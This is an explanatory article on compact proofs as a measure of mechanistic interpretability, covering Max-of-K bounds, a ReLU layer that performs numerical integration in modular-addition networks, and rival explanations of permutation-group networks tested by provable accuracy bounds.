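A stricter test would measure understanding independently of the proof, for example by how well people predict the effect of changing a weight, and then check whether those who score better write shorter proofs. The paper doesn't include such a test. The closest later work compares rival explanations of the same networks, which perform group operations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites that study and one on modular addition as showing that more detailed explanations give better bounds.

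### Tighter bounds where the interpretation fits better

The paper's second finding concerns proofs of the same length. The interpretation treats the table of attention scores as having rank one in all 151 networks, but this description fits some networks better than others. A simple measure of the fit is the ratio of the first singular value to the second, which averages about 620 with a standard deviation of about 130. A higher ratio means the interpretation leaves out less.

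Gross and colleagues plotted this ratio against the tightness of the bound for sub-cubic proofs that use the rank-one approximation. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the best-fitting line was

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44,

with an R² of 0.41, meaning that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. The line gives a tightness of about 0.54 for a network one standard deviation below the average ratio and about 0.59 for a network one standard deviation above it. The verifier does the same amount of work for both.

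The same strategy shows an upward trend in the other settings too:

| Inputs | Vocabulary | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.22 |

This is better evidence than the correlation with unexplained dimensionality, because the ratio is a property of the weights and anyone can compute it without a proof. It also reflects differences between networks with almost the same accuracy. Nearly all these networks answer more than 99% of inputs correctly, but their provable bounds vary with how well the interpretation fits.

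Still, we would expect a trend like this from how the verifier works. It computes the rank-one piece exactly and uses the worst case for the rest, so a larger remainder loosens the bound. The trend confirms that the bound depends on faithfulness as intended. The finding covers one table in one kind of network, and most of the variation in tightness has other causes.

### Why more understanding goes with weaker bounds

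Across all the proofs, the relationship reverses, and proofs that rely on more of the interpretation have weaker bounds. The slides for Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a talk on the project, list as a puzzle why more structure doesn't always mean a better bound.

Among proofs of one type, a more faithful interpretation goes with a tighter bound, but when all the types are pooled, more understanding goes with a looser one. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside every group reverses in the combined data. The label fits only roughly, because "understanding" means how closely each network matches a fixed interpretation in the first trend, and how much of the interpretation the proof relies on in the second.

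They explain that using an interpretation to shorten a proof is a form of compression, which usually loses information. A smaller image file has less detail than a larger one, even if the software that made it is excellent. Similarly, unless the network's behavior can be compressed without loss, a shorter proof will have a weaker bound however good the understanding behind it. The fair comparison is between proofs of the same length, and those that use understanding do far better than the brute-force baseline.

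The reply makes sense of the data, but it also makes a weak bound harder to interpret. In the same passage, Gross and colleagues say that the weak bounds suggest gaps in their understanding. So a bound of 70% may reflect a loss that no amount of insight could avoid, or something the researchers missed. Telling which requires knowing the best bound that any proof of that length could reach. Gross told Filan in the AXRP interview that bounds should be compared with this optimum, and that much of the apparent room for improvement probably lies beyond it. He had not calculated the optimum for these networks.

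The max row-diff trick more than doubles the bound in the proofs with low-rank attention scores, while the length and the unexplained dimensionality stay about the same. But the trick works for any product of matrices and has nothing to do with the network's task of finding the largest number, so someone could use it to get the better bound without learning anything new about the network. A better score alone therefore doesn't show whether someone understands the model better or is better at bounding errors.

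In the AXRP interview, Gross draws a related distinction between explaining how the task can be done at all and explaining how this particular network, with its small imperfections, ends up doing it in roughly that way. The first can involve elegant mathematics, while the second mostly involves multiplying matrices and keeping track of errors. He agreed that this work was fiddly and somewhat lacking in insight, although the same methods carried over from Max-of-K to later case studies.

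A proof has to account for the structure that is in a network and also rule out behavior that isn't. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. Describing the processes of growth is not enough, because a tiny dose of some poison would stop them, so a complete account must also establish that nothing in the body acts like such a poison. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the structure and little on ruling out other behavior. Gross said that existing interpretability does horribly by the standard of compact proofs, but he attributed much of that to its different aim. A researcher can discover meaningful structure in a network and still be a long way from a proof.

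### What the proofs taught

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 short proofs and report that the proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights", which is some evidence that short proofs do not supply understanding. Even the fact about the direct path was already visible in a plot of that path's table.

Max-of-K may be too simple to hold surprises. Modular addition is harder, and each time Gross got stuck shortening the proof for it, he found on inspection that he had misjudged how well he understood that step. He benefited more from attempting the proof and seeing where the attempt failed than from reading a finished one. This supports using proofs to find gaps in an explanation, which is a narrower claim than that a short proof teaches its reader how a network works.

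### Compressing the computation, not the weights

Researchers who want compressed explanations disagree about what to compress. In an online exchange with Gross, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that it was premature to worry about trading off an explanation's completeness against its length. He said he understood how GPT-4 can talk no better than a 17th-century scholar would understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs the basic idea of a combustion engine, not a description of every plate and cable. Similarly, Bushnaq wanted a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself.

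Gross answered that a parts list is the wrong thing to measure. The uncompressed explanation of a network is the full record of running it on every input in its training data, and the weights are only a small part of that record. For the car, it would be a frame-by-frame account of the motion, including how a spark forms and how gasoline ignites and expands. A scholar who accepted those two facts could follow the account and eventually be convinced that the car can move. The scholar would then need to make the account short enough to hold in mind, and Gross equates that compression with understanding.

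The choice matters because a list of weights can be short and explain nothing. It specifies the network's behavior completely, but one still has to run the network to learn what it does with an input. In the AXRP interview, Gross gave a target for a good explanation by comparing it with running the network on a whole dataset, which takes work proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. A very good explanation would let the verifier go through the weights once and the data once. With a million of each (invented figures), that is about two million steps instead of a trillion. The Max-of-K proofs take even less than one step per input. The basic sub-cubic proof covers 16.8 million sequences in about two million operations. This is possible because the inputs are all the combinations of four numbers, so the verifier can count them by formula, which it could not do for a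 collection of real text.

This answers Bushnaq's complaint about parts lists, but not his question of how a machine could talk at all. A proof about GPT-4 would instead measure how well an explanation fits GPT-4. Gross said that once a proof is down to one pass over the weights and one over the data, nearly all the remaining work is in matching the explanation to the network. He acknowledged that there could still be more to understand about how the task is possible, but proof length would no longer measure progress on that question.

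### Proof length among the marks of a good explanation

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to examine what makes one explanation better than another in interpretability. They collect "explanatory virtues" from four philosophical traditions. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They then rate how well four methods take these virtues into account: clustering a network's inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations into simpler features), circuit analysis and compact proofs. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs, so the rating isn't independent.

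They consider three virtues the most important for choosing between explanations:

- Simplicity, which can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
- Fruitfulness, which is success in predicting things that were unknown when someone proposed the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, so that changing a detail spoils the explanation.

The tilt of the Earth's axis is a hard-to-vary explanation of winter because every detail helps explain the season, whereas the Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone visits Hades would work as well with other gods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit would raise the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity.

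Compact proofs do well on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria for good explanations. The tightness of the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity, so the method accounts for two virtues that usually conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a non-vacuous bound generally requires an explanation that traces cause and effect through the network. By their criteria, a complete record of the network's computation is a valid explanation but not a good one, because it handles every input separately and predicts nothing new. They give compact proofs only a moderate rating for appeal to general laws, though this is still higher than their ratings for the other three methods.

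Fruitfulness is harder to judge from a single proof, because the bound already covers every input in a fixed distribution, so no new inputs from it remain to test the explanation. The 151 networks provide some evidence, since Gross and colleagues worked out the interpretation on only one of them, yet the cubic bound varied little across the set, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. An explanation that fit only the quirks of one network would not have given such similar bounds on the others.

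### Whether a person has to be able to read it

A person can read the soundness argument and the design of the verifier, but nobody reads two million arithmetic operations. In the Max-of-K study, the argument and design make sense to a reader because people wrote them around an interpretation they already had. The measure doesn't require such an interpretation, since a proof may contain values that a search found and nobody can explain. The gaps in the sub-cubic proofs are a mild example, because no one has to know why the best gap is 2 in one case and 5 in another.

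This becomes important if AI systems write the proofs. A short, tight proof would show that the network has structure and that the AI system found a way to exploit it, but a person might still be unable to restate that structure as an idea. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a relevant virtue of explanations, local decodability, which means that a reader can look up one part without working through the whole. If a compressed explanation lacks this virtue, answering even a small question takes a lot of computation, and they conclude that such an explanation is no use for human understanding.

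Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) grades explanations by the length of their description, and acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and so are a poor model of human beings. Proof length accounts for computation, so a short description that takes very long to unpack doesn't count as simple. But it gives the same weight to a step that a person would find obvious as to one that no person could follow.

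## Can the proofs get inside a nonlinear layer?

The Max-of-K networks have no ReLU layer, and Gross and colleagues left such layers to future work. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses them in a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. All four authors had worked on the Max-of-K paper.

### Why ReLU layers resist compression

When one matrix directly follows another, a verifier can multiply them together in advance, as the cubic Max-of-K verifier did for the attention scores. Yip and colleagues note that a chain of k matrices, each m by m, reduces to a single matrix with m² entries. If there is a ReLU between each matrix and the next, the matrices can't be combined this way, and a full description needs all km² entries.

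The shortcut fails because applying ReLU to a sum is different from applying it to each part and adding the results. For example, applying ReLU to 3 and −2 separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applying it to their sum gives 1. A verifier therefore can't tabulate each input's contribution separately and add them up. For two inputs with 59 possible values each, separate tables would need 118 rows, while a table of all pairs needs 3,481 and requires, in effect, running the layer on every pair.

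### Clock and pizza

Addition modulo 59 wraps around after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network has one attention layer and one ReLU layer. Yip and colleagues fixed the attention at one half for each input number instead of having the network compute it, so the ReLU layer is the only nonlinear part. That layer has 512 neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, then adds the result to each of the 59 logits, scaled by a separate weight for each logit.

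The trained network was already known to get all 3,481 pairs right. The aim was to bound what the ReLU layer does without running it on every pair. Running every pair takes about 105 million multiplications for the output weights alone.

Two earlier studies had worked out much of the algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a similar transformer with ordinary attention that adds modulo 113. It represents the numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles, a method now known as the clock algorithm. If neighboring numbers are 12/59 of a turn apart, the circle has frequency 12. Write k for that step as an angle, so that the number a sits at angle ka. The network can then combine the two inputs with a school identity,

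cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb),

and a similar one for the sine. It gives each possible output c a logit proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. On a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the scores from several circles (five in this case) with different frequencies.

The clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, and attention can do this. A network with fixed attention needs another method, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found one. The network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at angle k(a + b)/2, and the ReLU layer then doubles the angle. The resulting logits are

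|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of a trained network, this formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They named the method after pizza because the right answer depends on which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. The method is weaker when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the center and its direction is hard to read.

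Neither study explained how the weights of the ReLU layer produce its output. Nanda and colleagues computed the neurons' activations on all inputs and fitted formulas to them, with a good fit for 433 of 512 neurons. Zhong and colleagues, studying a related network, wrote out the 44 neurons that serve one circle and plotted their combined output, which closely followed a cosine of twice the angle. The plot shows that these neurons double the angle, but not why their weights have this effect.

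### One rectangle per neuron

Yip and colleagues answered this by treating each neuron's weights as waves. The neuron's input varies like a cosine as a function of a, and its output weights form another wave as a function of c, where a and c each range from 0 to 58. Each wave has a frequency and a phase, the angle at which it starts. In the network they studied most closely, the main frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights. The dominant frequency is nearly always the same in both, and the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

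Take a neuron with input phase φ. Leaving aside its overall size, it receives

½ cos(ka + φ) + ½ cos(kb + φ) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron with this frequency. Its size can move outside the sum over neurons, where it becomes the extra factor in the pizza formula, and its sign turns out not to affect the result. What remains of the neuron's contribution to the logit for c is

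ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ).

The phases of the neurons are spread around the whole circle, so adding up these contributions approximates an integral over all phases. That integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The substitution θ = φ + k(a + b)/2 shows why. The ReLU term becomes ReLU[cos θ], which no longer depends on the inputs. The output phase is double the input phase, so the shift doubles too, and the output weight becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). Expanding this weight gives a cos 2θ term and a sin 2θ term. The sine term's contribution integrates to zero over the full circle, and the cosine term leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU[cos θ] · cos 2θ, which is ⅔.

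A standard way to estimate an integral is to cover the area under the curve with rectangles. In Yip and colleagues' interpretation, each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where on the curve to read the height, and the size of its weights determines the width. More neurons give narrower rectangles and a better estimate. For a + b = c = 0, the exact value is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons of equal size would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693.

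*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), an earlier workshop version, presents this as evidence against the idea that neurons only detect whether a feature is present. One neuron's output gives little information about the sum of a and b, but together the neurons compute a continuous quantity.

### Bounding the error with a slope limit

If the layer approximates an integral with a known value, a verifier only has to bound the error of the approximation. Yip and colleagues first split ReLU as ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so a verifier can handle it with separate tables for a and b. It also integrates to zero at a neuron's main frequency, so the rectangles have to approximate only the integral of |x|/2.

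In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found direct support for this split. They trained ReLU networks to add modulo 23 and found the same single frequencies, doubled phases and even spread. They then replaced ReLU in a trained network without changing its weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they used |x| but fell to 4.1%, about chance, when they used x.

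The error bound uses the fact that the curve can't be very steep. Apart from the factor ½, the curve is |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ), and its slope never exceeds 2 in either direction, whatever a, b and c are. Suppose a neuron reads off the height at phase φᵢ. At another phase x, the curve can differ from that height by at most 2|x − φᵢ|. Adding this up across the width of each rectangle, and then over all rectangles, gives

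error ≤ 2 · Σᵢ ∫ |x − φᵢ| dx,

where each integral runs over the width of that neuron's rectangle. A rectangle of width w centered on its phase adds w²/2 to the bound, and one that lies off to the side adds more.

This sum doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one calculation covers all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and an output. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of neurons. The verifier adds an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. Because the curve repeats every half turn, the verifier can tighten the bound by placing neurons from both halves of the circle on one half, which makes the rectangles half as wide.

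Yip and colleagues report the error relative to the average size of the integral. Assuming the integral is zero gives an error of 1 on this scale, so a bound of 1 or more would be vacuous.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual error. Part of the gap comes from the slope limit, which covers the worst case, where the curve moves away from every rectangle at the steepest possible rate and always in the harmful direction. The actual curve is usually less steep, and it tends to be above the rectangle on one side and below it on the other, so much of the error cancels.

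The rest of the looseness comes from how the network spaces its neurons. For frequency 12, neighboring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is nearly as irregular as random placement. When the verifier places the rectangles side by side, some end up away from the phases used to calculate their heights, and the error bound increases with that distance. Crowded stretches of the circle partly compensate for sparse ones next to them, but Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate by how much. They attribute the loose bounds to this gap in their understanding of the integration. Accounting for the cancellation within a rectangle seems to depend more on better numerical analysis than on knowing more about the network.

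### What the bound leaves out

These figures bound the error in the ReLU layer's output but not the network's accuracy. An accuracy bound would have to show that the right answer's logit is higher than the other 58. This is hard to show because, on a single circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.994 times as much as the right one. The network distinguishes them by combining four circles, so the proof would have to combine the errors of all four.

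The calculation also covers a simplified layer in which each neuron has only its main frequency. Yip and colleagues list the terms that a complete bound would need, including the layer's constant offsets and the paths that bypass it. They leave these terms to future work, along with checking the entire network in time proportional to its number of weights. The study shows how to replace the most computationally demanding step of a compact proof with one that takes little computation, but it doesn't contain a finished proof like those for Max-of-K.

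Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. They calculated error bounds only for the 100 networks in which every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. (In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons failed to match.) The 100 networks have 358 main frequencies in total, and for 295 of these (82%), the actual errors were all below 0.1. The median bound for those 295 was 0.40, compared with 0.85 from assuming zero, and 99% of the bounds were better than assuming zero. This is good evidence that the account applies beyond one network. But the sample contains only cases that fit the account, and they picked out the 295 by measuring the actual errors on all inputs. In the Max-of-K study, by contrast, the verifiers ran on every network.

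### What the second frequency does

The analysis also explained why the clock formula fits this network's logits better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the pizza formula should describe the network. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from |x|/2, the pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock formula. The clock formula's better fit to the full logits therefore came from the remaining part.

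They traced it to a second, weaker wave in each neuron. Its frequency is almost always twice the main one, so neurons with frequency 12 also respond at 24. Its phase is twice the main phase plus half a turn. Treated on its own, this wave adds to the logit for c an amount proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)).

If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, k(a − b) is half a turn and −cos(k(a − b)) equals 1, so the second wave strengthens the signal for the right answer where the pizza method fails. If a and b coincide, the second wave weakens that signal, but the main signal is strongest there. If the second wave were a quarter as strong as the first (an invented figure), the total signal would range from 0.25 for opposite points to 0.75 for coinciding ones, instead of from 0 to 1, so it would depend less on the distance between a and b, as in the clock formula.

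Zhong and colleagues had already found "accompanying pizzas", extra circles that compensate for opposite pairs, and their formula is the same up to a constant. They concluded that these circles matter little in the finished network, because removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Yip and colleagues added that the same neurons carry both waves, and that the second wave accounts for the clock-like logits. Unlike the Max-of-K proofs, the attempt to compress this layer taught the researchers something new about a network that many considered well understood. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level details.

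### Which other layers might allow this

Yip and colleagues call their approach the infinite-width lens because it treats a layer as an approximation to one with infinitely many neurons. It works if the neurons can be arranged along a line or circle so that neighbors contribute similarly on every input, and if each neuron's weight matches its distance from its neighbors. In modular addition, the phase provides this arrangement.

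Even for the same task, the details depend on the network's design. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with separate input weights for a and b. Their weights follow square waves, which jump between two levels, instead of cosines. The output phase is still the sum of the two input phases, as Gromov (2023) derived in *Grokking modular arithmetic* for networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU. But because of the jumps, a curve built from square waves has no limit on its slope, so the error bound would need a different argument.

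*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU networks with cosine weights and random phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. That result applies to weights chosen by formula and holds only in the limit. When Swaroop built such networks for addition modulo 97, they were right on 37% of inputs with 64 neurons and 99.99% with 512. A compact proof has to establish that one particular trained network has enough neurons in the right places. Yip and colleagues describe the work this took as highly labor-intensive and think the approach will need automated tools before it has any practical use.

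## Can a proof expose an incomplete explanation?

Modular addition is one of many tasks that combine two elements of a mathematical group into a third. Two earlier papers gave conflicting explanations of networks trained on another such task. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation that connects the two, then used compact proofs to find out how much accuracy the different explanations could guarantee.

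### Combining permutations

A group is a set of elements with an associative rule for combining any two of them. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The main example in this study is S5, whose elements are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and the result is also one of the 120.

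The order matters, unlike in addition. If three objects are arranged as A B C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B C A. Making the same swaps in reverse order gives C A B.

The network receives two permutations x and y and has to output xy, which means doing y and then x. There are 120² = 14,400 pairs. The network has a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a weight for x to a weight for y and applies ReLU. For every candidate answer z, it then multiplies the result by a separate weight and adds the product to z's logit.

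### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains these networks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every group element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock algorithm is a special case. In the paper's explanation, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them in its ReLU layer, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. In the network the paper studies most closely, two representations account for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The paper does not explain how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

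In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same setup and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. Instead, they noticed that a neuron's weights take only a few distinct values. For example, one neuron's response depends on whether xy moves the object in place 1 to place 5. Its weight for y depends only on where y moves that object, and its weight for x depends only on the place from which x moves an object to place 5. If the two places are the same, the object that started in place 1 ends up in place 5.

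In their illustration, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron subtracts one place's value from the other's. The difference is zero exactly when xy moves the object to place 5. A positive difference activates the neuron, which then favors the candidates that move the object somewhere else. Another neuron, with the signs reversed, activates when the difference is negative. The permutations that move place 1 to place 5 form a coset, and the 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place are enough to identify any permutation.

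### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues found that the two explanations describe different aspects of one structure. For S5, this structure is usually a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each place. For permutations of four objects, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Each permutation corresponds to a 4-by-4 matrix that moves the five vectors onto one another. These matrices form a representation, and the permutations that move one given vector to another given vector form a coset.

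Here, a place's value is the projection of its vector onto a fixed direction. Wu and colleagues prove that a single neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Their new findings concern how the weights fit together. All the neurons that use a given set of vectors share one direction, so they use the same five values. Each of the 25 pairs of vectors has a neuron, or several that add up to one neuron, and the pair also determines that neuron's output weights.

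Together, these facts make the sum over neurons simple. Write v(p) for the value of place p, and let w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which means undoing y, doing the candidate z, and undoing x. If z is the right answer, w leaves everything in place, and otherwise w is the discrepancy between the candidate and the right answer. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant, the logit of z is

−Σₚ ReLU[v(w(p)) − v(p)].

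For the right answer, every term is zero. If the five values differ, any other w moves at least one place to a place with a higher value, because the increases and decreases add up to zero, so every wrong answer gets a lower logit. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the best wrong answers score −2. The networks also have neurons that track whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and their contribution also depends only on w.

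This account also explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional irreducible representations (ones that do not split into smaller ones) much more often than the other. The matrix explanation had left this open. The common representation needs at least five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons.

### Checking the ideal network once

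An idealized network that follows this description exactly can be checked by running it on one input pair. Its logits depend only on w, so every pair produces the same 120 logits in a different order, and the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer is the same for all 14,400 pairs.

A trained network only approximates the ideal, so the proof has to account for the difference. The verifier receives the network's weights, the group, and an interpretation that assigns each neuron a representation, a set of vectors and a direction. It then works as follows:

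1. It checks that the group permutes each set of vectors, that the neurons for a set share one direction, and that every pair of vectors counts equally. From the interpretation it builds the idealized network.
2. It runs the idealized network on one pair to find the lead, M.
3. For each of the 14,400 pairs, it computes a limit L on how much of this lead the real network could lose. The real network may give the right answer a lower logit than the ideal one does, and may give a wrong answer a higher one.
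4. It counts the pairs for which M is greater than L and divides by 14,400.

As in the Max-of-K proofs, a pair that fails this test counts as wrong, even though the network may answer it correctly.

The verifier needs less computation than brute force because it bounds the logits of the wrong answers together. Brute force multiplies 128 neuron outputs by the weights for 120 candidates on every pair, about 221 million multiplications in all. The verifier treats the neuron outputs as one long vector and computes only its length. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so this length and the size of the weight errors bound all 120 logits at once. The work per pair is then proportional to 128 instead of 128 × 120. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the weight errors line up with the neuron outputs in the most harmful way.

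### Why a false interpretation does no harm

In the Max-of-K study, Gross and colleagues built the interpretation into the design of the verifier. Here it is a separate input that differs from network to network, so the soundness argument has to cover it as well. For any weights θ, group G and interpretation π,

V(θ, G, π) ≤ true accuracy of θ on G.

The inequality must hold even if the interpretation π is nonsense, so the verifier checks the claimed structure and computes the distance to the real weights itself. If the verifier accepted π as true, someone could supply an interpretation that declares the accuracy to be 100%. An interpretation that assigns neurons to the wrong vectors produces an idealized network far from the real one, which makes L larger and the bound lower.

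Soundness also makes it safe to find interpretations by an unreliable method. Wu and colleagues automated the search, but the step that clusters the neurons' vectors was fragile, so they ran the search several times for each network and kept the interpretation with the highest bound. Every attempt gives a valid lower bound, so the highest one is valid too, whereas reporting the best of several attempts at a statistical test would inflate the result. Because the bound is valid however the interpretation was found, the interpretation could also come from an untrusted AI system.

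### Half the networks resist

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and ran three verifiers on each:

| Verifier | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| Vector-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

There is no separate verifier for the matrix explanation, which treats the ReLU layer as a black box. The number of operations grows more slowly than for brute force by a factor of the group's size, but with only 120 elements the measured speedup is modest, about threefold.

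Few of the networks had a bound near the average of 50.4%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not fit the explanation. In total, 45 networks failed to fit it in at least one of two ways.

In some networks, the direction varies from neuron to neuron. The neurons then use different values for the same place, so the sum no longer depends only on w. As a result, one run of an idealized network can't represent all pairs. These networks also have larger weights and a higher loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), which suggests that training reached a worse solution.

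In other networks, some pairs of vectors have no neuron, so the sum over pairs is incomplete. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral, but they haven't shown this.

The 55 networks with neither defect have an average bound of 91.7%. These networks account for nearly all of the overall average, so the bounds for the 45 defective networks must have been close to zero.

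All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions of single neurons and had close to 100% accuracy, so checking either would not have revealed the defects. Wu and colleagues report that they discovered the gap in their understanding by trying to prove bounds and failing. They could tell from the zeros which networks to examine, but still had to work out what was different about them.

The explanation fits fewer of the networks trained on some other groups. For permutations of four objects, 48% of the networks had one of the two defects. For the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% did, mostly because pairs were missing. Doubling the width of those networks did not help much. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss, which reflects how confident a network is in its answers, but got no meaningful bound even for S5.

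### What a zero bound can mean

The coset verifier could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network, although the neurons' input weights are nearly constant on cosets. Its idealized network gives the right answer the highest score, but by a margin much smaller than the bound on the difference between the idealized and real networks. For one network that Wu and colleagues use as an illustration, the vector-set verifier guarantees 100% accuracy, while the coset verifier guarantees 0%.

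This is partly because the coset explanation leaves much unspecified. Many choices of values cancel when the two places match, but some also nearly cancel when the places differ, which would make the network unreliable. The explanation requires the output weights to be lower on the coset than elsewhere, but does not specify them further. It also omits the large constant offsets that the network adds to its logits. Wu and colleagues trained further networks without these offsets to give the coset verifier a better chance, but the bounds were still zero.

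The fault could also lie in the translation from explanation to proof. Wu and colleagues concede that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary, since no formal procedure turns an informal explanation into a verifier. The coset explanation was also a rival to their own, and its supporters might have translated it better.

They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation if proving it takes much less work than brute force, because the proof has accounted for everything in the network that could have spoiled the result. A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, which may be false or incomplete, or correct but poorly translated into a proof.

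A bound of zero is more informative when the same verifier succeeds on other networks. The vector-set verifier proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks of the same design, so its translation of the explanation can work, and it made sense to look for a difference in the networks where it failed. The coset verifier never succeeded, so we can't tell whether its zeros come from a weak explanation or a weak translation.

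### Interventions that any explanation would pass

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation by altering trained networks and checking whether the effects matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so there are no useful cosets and the coset explanation can't apply. The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks for each task:

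| Intervention | Permutations (S5) | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centered on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centered on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The modular-addition networks had less training and are more sensitive to noise, but every intervention has the same kind of effect on both tasks.

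Replacing ReLU with |x| lowers the loss on S5 because it roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident. The logits double because, as in modular addition, only the |x|/2 part of ReLU survives when the neurons are added up. Stander and colleagues had considered the lower loss a very strange property that the matrix explanation does not predict.

These interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, for instance if swapping the weights for x and y had done no harm. Passing them supports it only weakly, since networks without useful cosets pass them too. Compact proofs are roughly the reverse, better at supporting an explanation than at refuting one, and Wu and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

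Wu and colleagues also replaced the weights of their well-explained networks with the idealized ones, and the loss fell in every case. This is a much more specific test than ablation, because the new weights come entirely from the explanation. But it doesn't bound the accuracy of the original network, and it too measures only faithfulness.

### Later work on these networks

Part of the explanation now has theoretical support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and that train on every pair. It proves that, with probability one, training drives each neuron toward a single irreducible representation. The neuron's input and output weights also align in the way that Wu and colleagues had observed. For groups in which the order of combination matters,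 such as S5, the theorem describes neurons one at a time. It therefore supports the structure found in all 100 networks, but doesn't explain why the neurons share a direction in only some of them.

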